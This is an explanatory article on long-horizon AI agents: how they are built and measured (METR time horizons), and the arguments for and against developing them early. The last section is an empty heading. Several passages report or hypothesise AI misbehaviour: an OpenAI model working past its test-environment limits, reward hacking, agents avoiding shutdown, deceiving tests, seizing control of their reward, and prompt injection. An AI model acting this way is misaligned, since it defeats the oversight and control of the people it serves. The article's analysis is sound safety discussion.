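# Long-horizon AI agents as a research choice at AI developers

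## What long-horizon agents are and how developers build them

A long-horizon AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many dependent steps, over hours or days, with little human supervision. It takes an action with a tool, observes the result, and uses it to choose the next action, repeating this until it finishes or runs out of budget, whereas a chatbot returns one answer and waits for the next message. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI developers have invested heavily in these agents, which can now write software, do office work and run experiments. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about whether developers were right to pursue them early, at this speed, or at all.

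Three decisions are easily confused in that dispute. The first is to research a capability, which means putting computing power and staff into training a model to, say, operate a computer. The second is to use the resulting model inside the company, and the third is to release it to customers. These decisions can be weeks or months apart. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. A company can undo a release by cutting off access, but it can't easily lose the knowledge of how to train the model, and its own staff may have been using the model for internal work all along.

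### One step of computer use

Computer use means that a model operates ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a cursor and keyboard. Developers previously built special tools to suit the model, but with computer use it works with the programs people already have. Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024, partly to deal with its safety problems while models were still weak. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains how it works.

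Suppose a user asks an agent to export March's invoices from an accounting program. The software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, together with the request and a record of the steps so far. The model generates reasoning in text, for example that the list of invoices is open and the export button is at the upper right. It then works out how many pixels across and down the cursor must go. Anthropic found that training its model to count pixels accurately was critical, because without that skill the model struggled to give mouse commands. The output is a short instruction, such as to click 1,140 pixels from the left edge and 85 from the top. The software moves the cursor, clicks, and takes a new screenshot. If a menu has opened, the next step is to pick a file format. If the screen looks the same as before, the model can try again.

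The model therefore works from a series of stills, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook. The model doesn't see a notification that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. At launch it also could not drag or zoom. The researchers had trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and were surprised that it could then operate other software and retry when it met an obstacle. It also made odd mistakes. While Anthropic was filming its demonstrations, the model clicked the control that stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost.

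### From one step to a long task

Exporting the invoices might take a dozen steps. An agent that repeats the loop a few hundred times can attempt a task that would take a person a day. Many agents use the same loop but type commands into a terminal and read the text that comes back, instead of working through a screen.

Counting steps is a poor way to define a long task, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything in the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated errors can also inflate the count, stretching a job of twenty operations to eighty. The paper instead calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on keeping track of earlier state, maintaining dependencies between steps, or recovering from trouble. METR's *Task-Completion Time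 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each repair exposes a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the previous repairs.

Long tasks are hard because later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the task, it completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Small gains in per-step reliability therefore let agents complete much longer tasks. This calculation underestimates agents that notice and repair their mistakes, and learning to do so accounts for a good part of the recent progress.

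### Two routes to autonomy

Developers first tried to get models trained for conversation to do long tasks by building a program around them, called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, some form of memory and a loop in which to act. A well-known early example is AutoGPT, which the programmer Toran Bruce Richards published in March 2023. After a user typed in a goal, the program prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to break it into smaller tasks and name the next action. The program then ran that action, such as searching the web or writing a file, saved notes and fed the result back to the model. AutoGPT attracted a great deal of attention but completed few large tasks, because it tended to repeat the same failed step.

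GPT-4 showed the same weakness in later tests with a better scaffold. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 2 of 32 by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting work without checking it, though o1 was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4.

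Scaffolds vary in how much they do. The basic one in that study lets the model issue one Python or terminal command at a time, returns the output, and trims the history to fit the model's input. A more elaborate one, used for o1, has the model write a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and then score all six twice. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average score. Such engineering helps, but the choice of model matters far more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, the length of task GPT-4o could manage fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and that of o3, a later OpenAI model, fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Under either setup, o3 could manage tasks more than ten times as long as GPT-4o could.

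The other route changes the model itself. In end-to-end reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model whole tasks and rewards only the final outcome. In a simplified coding example, the model makes many attempts to fix the same bug, each a chain of dozens or hundreds of actions, and a program runs the project's tests on every result. Training then adjusts the model to make the chains that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. If reading the error message before editing the file or checking its work before submitting raises the pass rate, training strengthens that habit without anyone instructing the model to do it. Training also strengthens any trick that passes the tests without fixing the bug, a problem known as reward hacking.

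This method needs outcomes that a machine can check. Coding and mathematics have many such outcomes, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in both. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

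Today's agents combine the two routes by running a model trained on long tasks inside a scaffold, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold in an afternoon, as AutoGPT's many imitators did. But training a leading model end to end on long tasks requires the model's weights, many checkable tasks and a lot of computing power, so only a handful of companies can choose to do it.

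### Measuring how long a task an agent can manage

The most widely cited measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced it in March 2025, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

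Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of these tasks against the clock, in more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each model. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the formula gives a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. When t equals h, p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how steeply the curve falls around that point. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

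*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025. The ratio of the two is close to 4, so β is close to 1. The predicted success rate is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, on a two-hour task, which is about twice the 50% horizon, and 11% on an eight-hour task. It reaches 90% only on tasks of six or seven minutes or less. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

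That gap is wider than it would be if an agent had a constant risk of failure for every minute of the task, in which case its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap is probably wider partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

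One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, clarified that the horizon measures how much human work an agent can replace with a 50% chance of success, not, as people often assume, how long the agent can work alone. The agent is usually much faster than the human. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The figure applies to software tasks. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that relies on reading the screen, partly because of poor perception.

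### The trend, and why the measure is running out

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. They suggest that reinforcement learning on outcomes may explain the faster growth after 2024, but say the speedup could have been a one-time boost from easy improvements.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. Some of that acceleration comes from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread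 of difficulty.

The table gives the revised estimates for five models, followed by two later ones. Cotra (2026) discusses the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
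| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR published its Mythos estimate, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are long. None exceeds 30 hours, according to a technical note published in March (METR, 2026), so the data barely constrain the long end of the fitted curve. The fit therefore depends heavily on short tasks, and doing better on those can lower the estimate. Replacing Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

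Individual tasks also carry too much weight. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to a little over seven hours, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few machine-learning exercises among them.

The human completion times are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the rest are estimates. The March note estimates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It adds that the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, and that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounts for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and this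 correction raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

This affects the growth rate less than the individual figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that shifts every model by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend. But equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Quick doublings in that flat range are weaker evidence of progress than equally quick doublings at longer task lengths.

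METR has since begun to use other evidence. In September 2026, it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a single exercise in training a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that METR's 20 November update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds models weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

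### A test on paid work

Almost all the tasks used to measure the time horizon have clear instructions, need little background knowledge and can be scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8%, though models improved over time about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. Background knowledge also affects how long a task takes people. On a handful of real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

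The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. By November 2026 the figure had reached 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

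In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees.

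## The case for building agents early

Two years before Epoch AI's test, agents could barely operate a computer. When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, its model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary software. The next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70 to 75%. Anthropic saw this weakness as a reason to go ahead, since a weak agent's mistakes do little harm and a developer can learn from them. OpenAI has made a related argument for releasing AI systems in small steps, and both companies also point to how useful agents are. The researcher Paul Christiano had a different concern, that neglecting agents could lead to a sudden jump in ability later, when it would do more harm.

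### Meeting the problems while models are weak

Anthropic started from the view that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply cognitive skills it already has, and does little to increase those skills. For example, a model that can explain how to file an expense claim can file one once it controls a cursor.

Anthropic then checked the model against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model is. It concluded that the model remained at AI Safety Level 2, so existing safeguards were enough. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. Anthropic therefore judged it "likely better" to introduce computer use right away and start on its safety problems than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

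Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Computer use gives a model new ways to apply its skills without making it much more skilled.
2. Some developer will give models this ability sooner or later, so the only choice is when.
3. Failures by weak models do limited damage.
4. Lessons from those failures help developers make stronger agents safe.
5. An early start doesn't bring dangerous models forward by so much that it cancels the benefit of the lessons.

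The assumption that agents could do only limited damage was fair in 2024. A model that fails 85% of its tasks is of little use to an attacker and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It could still harm an individual user, for instance if an attacker used text on a web page to trick it into sending out a private file. Anthropic warned of such prompt injection at the time.

The claim about existing skills also fitted that first model, which had trained on a few simple programs and could then operate many others. It fits later agents less well, because developers have since used end-to-end reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks. This training builds habits that a chatbot hardly needs, such as noticing at step 40 that step 12 went wrong. A developer that trains a model to work alone for days is adding ability, so it can't defend the decision by saying the model already had that ability.

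Building agents early helps safety only if lessons from weak agents carry over to strong ones. Some probably do. Logs, permission prompts, procedures for cutting off access, and the knowledge that web pages can carry hostile instructions are useful however capable the model is. Lessons about how an agent behaves are less likely to carry over. A weak agent may stop at a restriction only because it can't find a way around it, which would look like obedience in its record.

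OpenAI's years of experience with less persistent agents did not prepare it for a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met the limits of their test environment, while the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way past those limits. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behavior. Its controls on single actions were also inadequate, because steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to something the user would never have approved.

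### Learning from each release

If lessons become less useful as models change, a developer can try to keep each change small. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) describes this approach. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single leap, but it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that a developer then makes each new system safe by studying the one before it. Releasing each system shows how people misuse it and where it fails, gives society time to adapt, and delivers benefits. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and concludes that deployment helps safety.

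For agents, this means releasing one that works for minutes before one that works for hours. On this view, the drawback of holding agents back is that the first one the public encounters would be a strong one.

The argument depends on how much each model differs from the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that the approach works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of these differences. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated for models since 2023, the horizons of two models released three months apart differ by a factor of about 1.6, and those of two released a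 year apart by a factor of about 7. By this measure, frequent releases keep the changes fairly small. But behavior can change abruptly even when the horizon rises steadily. For example, an agent might become newly willing to work around restrictions. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

The best evidence for learning through use is OpenAI's response to failures in its long-running model. Staff were using the model under monitoring when the failures appeared, and the company paused their access. OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations,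 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

Monitored use exposed problems that the tests had missed. This supports a cautious trial of any new agent, but it gives less support to building agents early, because OpenAI learned these lessons from the strong model itself, and a developer that built the same model two years later could have run the same trial. The trial also didn't require a public release. Public users would have brought a wider range of tasks and some determined attackers, but OpenAI found the failures it describes internally.

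Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's account of its own history. The 2025 post attributed OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to its old expectation of a sudden leap. The post's original wording, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, was blunter than the current text and described the old approach as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power." According to Nolan, Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about the release, said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments, sharing lessons at each step, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a leap. He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify holding a model back.

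The argument for gradual deployment is that developers learn from each system, but this gives them no clear way to decide when not to build the next one. OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and says it might then limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

### Usefulness and revenue

Developers also build agents because people want them. Anthropic noted in 2024 that a vast amount of modern work happens on computers, and it expected models that could use ordinary software to make possible many applications that the assistants of the time could not support.

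Sales of coding agents support the case for building agents early. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025 and reported that its run-rate revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), put the figure above $14 billion in June. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the year's growth to business demand, primarily for Claude's coding abilities. Usage-based sales brought in 80% of the first-half revenue, so an agent that works for hours can earn far more than a chatbot that answers one question.

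People are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who set at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The number of active users grew more than fivefold over the same months. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

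The commercial success is uneven, however. Anthropic's business customers spend an average of less than $75 a month on each user who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The article also reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

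Revenue is good evidence that agents are useful to the people who buy them, but it doesn't measure harm to everyone else. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. According to Franzen, Anthropic also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with autonomous systems and that a severe incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover.

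Usefulness is also a reason to build agents eventually. It favors building them early only because each year of delay loses a year of benefits, and that loss has to be weighed against how much safer the delay would make them. Revenue is a safety argument only if a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding up the race. Anthropic clearly thinks it has to keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals otherwise.

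Early success also makes the choice hard to reverse. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. Some contracts require payment even for unused capacity. Anthropic could easily have dropped computer use in 2024, when it was an experiment, but by 2026 the company needed the income from agents to pay its bills.

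### The overhang argument

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) argues that early work on agents would reduce the risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities later, a benefit that doesn't depend on learning from the agents or selling them. Paul Christiano, who had helped start the group that became METR, was writing in July 2023, when an agent usually meant a scaffold such as AutoGPT around a model trained for conversation. Companies were spending billions of dollars on making models larger. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter a great deal, a small extra investment could one day produce a large jump in what AI can do. Such unused potential is called an overhang. Work on agents in 2023 would use up the easy improvements, so fewer would remain if investment surged later.

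Christiano illustrated the idea with a thought experiment in which humanity trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger research community and more computers of lower quality. He thinks this would have reduced the risk overall. Developers could not have scaled up their spending much more, so further progress would have been harder to achieve and easier to regulate.

The argument comes down to a short sum. Suppose that work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day now. Because it uses up easy improvements, progress is later slower than it would have been, which gives back r days. If a later day is worth v times as much for safety as a day now, the net effect, measured in present days, is:

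net effect = r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5. He put v at about 2, since technical work on risk should increase sharply once AI systems are dangerous, and researchers will then be able to study systems like the ones they worry about. With these numbers, the net effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. If work on agents brings progress forward by 30 days, society loses 30 days now and regains 15 later, each worth two of the days lost. The gain offsets the loss, even though powerful AI arrives 15 days sooner.

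The answer is sensitive to these guesses. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to +0.8 when v is 2. He also thought v might be much higher in many cases. For government policy, he judged one extra day in 2023 far better than two a few years earlier, and expected the value of a day to double several more times. The table shows the net effect for a few combinations of r and v, including a negative r, which he also thought possible.

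| Days returned later (r) | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's main purpose was to defend publishing information about what models can do, and he offered this argument as a reason to worry less if publication happened to speed up agents. He was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents. He tentatively guessed that it was positive, partly because he believed that agents built from readable steps are safer. He strongly discouraged anyone from accelerating agents for the sake of safety, partly because other researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

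### Does it still hold in 2026?

Christiano wrote in a footnote that r must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. r is above zero in areas with little investment, since they can expand easily later, and below zero in areas with heavy investment. By this reasoning, agents had a favorable r in 2023 only to the extent that developers were neglecting them.

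AI developers are not neglecting agents now. A single coding agent has sales of $14 billion a year, and developers train their main models to act as agents. Revenue isn't the same as investment, and the $8.95 billion that Franzen reports Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 covers much more than research on agents. Even so, by Christiano's rule, r should have fallen well below 0.5. If r is 0.1, a later day would have to be worth more than ten present days for acceleration to do more good than harm. If r is zero or negative, no value of v can make the sum positive.

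Developers' shift from scaffolds to end-to-end reinforcement learning pushes r down further. Christiano thought r was probably above zero for software and well below zero for computing hardware. A scaffold is almost pure software, whereas end-to-end reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power. Christiano also said that progress on the agents he had in mind would be marginally relevant at best to systems that developers optimize end to end, so his argument never clearly covered the agents that companies now sell.

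He mentioned an opposing view, that accelerating now creates momentum for more acceleration later, but said that nobody had really spelled it out and that the past decade of AI suggested the opposite. The commercial figures make the momentum view more plausible for agents, because income from coding agents helps pay for the computers that will train the next models. This effect would make r negative.

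The value of waiting has changed too. In 2023, later days were valuable because researchers would be able to study dangerous behavior in capable systems, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they now can. Speeding up agents in 2026 therefore uses up some of the time that the argument was meant to save. Days further in the future could be even more valuable, as Christiano expected for policy, but with r near zero that would make little difference.

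A narrower version of this argument may still hold. METR found agents far weaker at computer use that relies on reading the screen than at software tasks, and Christiano expected the work of adapting agents to particular fields to cause some of the later slowdown. Where such work is neglected and still takes few resources, doing it now could make a sudden jump later smaller.

Christiano thought the overhang argument was strongest if existing models could already transform society given the right agent design. But in that case, he concluded, the most important task would be to notice the overhang and slow down progress beyond GPT-4, using relatively safe models to do the work instead. Developers built the agents, but they also went on to build much stronger models.

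## The case against making autonomy a research goal

When Anthropic argued for introducing computer use early, it assumed that some developer would eventually build capable agents. Several groups of researchers reject that assumption, with arguments that are stronger in combination, and one group wants governments to forbid the most capable agents.

The case has four parts. With almost any goal, an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Developers can't specify exactly the goal they want or check which goal training has produced. Tests can't show that an agent is safe, because one capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to behave well just for the test. And people can get much of what they want from AI, including help with science, from systems that don't act on their own. If all four parts are right, a developer that makes autonomy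 a research goal risks catastrophe for benefits it could mostly get without autonomy.

### Handing over control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people cede to a system, the more risk they run. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls how a program runs.

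| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Which tools are on offer |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing built into the program |

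The paper collects claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news, and groups them under 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. For each value, it compares the benefits and risks at each level of autonomy. More autonomy can improve efficiency and helpfulness, but it can also increase the damage from errors, leaks and hijacking. The paper finds no clear benefit that only the highest level provides.

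"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" makes its most concrete argument about security. At the first four of its five levels of autonomy, developers control the code that the system can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way around such a block that nobody foresaw. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake.

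The paper lists risks and reasons about them, but it doesn't measure how often systems at each level fail. Its top level of autonomy now covers a lot of ordinary software, since Claude Code and Codex routinely write and run new code. The paper's narrower definition, which requires code "beyond predefined constraints", would exclude a coding agent confined to an isolated computer, as long as the isolation holds.

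The levels also do not measure how long an agent works. A multi-step agent with a dozen fixed tools could run for days, while a fully autonomous one might write a single script and stop. The argument therefore supports limiting an agent's tools and letting a person refuse its actions more than it supports limiting time horizons. Mitchell and colleagues favor semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides.

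### Goals, planning and the ability to act

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI, raises a more far-reaching objection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. The paper claims that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing and plays better than any person, but its only affordance is moving chess pieces.

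With all three ingredients in place, an agent can be dangerous without malice. It can't finish its task after someone turns it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, as does gaining money, access or influence. Hiding such plans also helps while the agent is weaker than the people around it. Taking control from people would presumably require a long and complicated plan, so Bengio and colleagues consider long-term planning an especially dangerous skill and list a short planning horizon among the possible safeguards. Since they wrote this, leading models' time horizons have grown more than tenfold.

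The agent also needs a goal that conflicts with what people want, and the paper describes two ways that training can produce one. The first is misspecification, where the developer rewards the wrong thing. The second is misgeneralization, where the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. The agent behaved perfectly in training, but when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

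Reinforcement learning adds a further risk, because a sufficiently capable agent could get the most reward by seizing control of the mechanism that issues it and then protecting that control. The objection is therefore especially strong for end-to-end reinforcement learning.

Bengio and colleagues say that nobody knows how likely these harms are, and they rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that when a harm could be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, the risk should be evaluated before anyone takes it. They predict that an agent will avoid shutdown because avoiding it would be useful. This prediction concerns systems that pursue goals consistently and look far ahead, and it may not fit an agent trained to finish a task and stop. But it becomes more relevant as developers train agents for longer tasks, because that training also rewards persistence in the face of obstacles.

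### Why passing a test proves little

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science* co-authored by Bengio, argues that testing agents before relying on them won't work for "long-term planning agents", because a sufficiently capable one has an incentive to deceive people and remove human oversight if it gets the opportunity.

A test that gives an agent no real opportunity to escape can't show what the agent would do with one, particularly if the agent can recognize the test. Offering a real opportunity would reveal more, but the test itself might then cause the disaster. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where the article's first author was a research fellow, says in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) that such systems "cannot be safely tested."

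Aviation regulators can demand less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because an aircraft doesn't fly differently when an inspector is aboard, whereas an AI agent might behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues add that testing can make the problem worse, because if developers discard or retrain every model they catch deceiving them, the models that remain may be those that deceive more skillfully.

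Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to make them. They also propose mandatory reporting. The ban covers building as well as release because, by their argument, even a laboratory test could be unsafe, and a rule that applied only from release would not prevent one.

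The hard part is deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable." Under the proposal's reasoning, a regulator can't wait for a test to reveal dangerous tendencies, so the line has to depend on capability or resources. The usual proxy is the computing power used in training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) objects that this proxy misses agents whose abilities come mainly from computation during use, and proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously. Time horizons might measure this, though METR can no longer measure them reliably for the best models.

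OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows that monitored use can still expose bad behavior. Testing therefore remains informative for now, though this doesn't refute the argument, which is about stronger agents. Developers may not notice when testing stops being informative, because an unsafe agent that had learned to pass the tests would produce the same results as a safe one.

### An AI that explains but does not act

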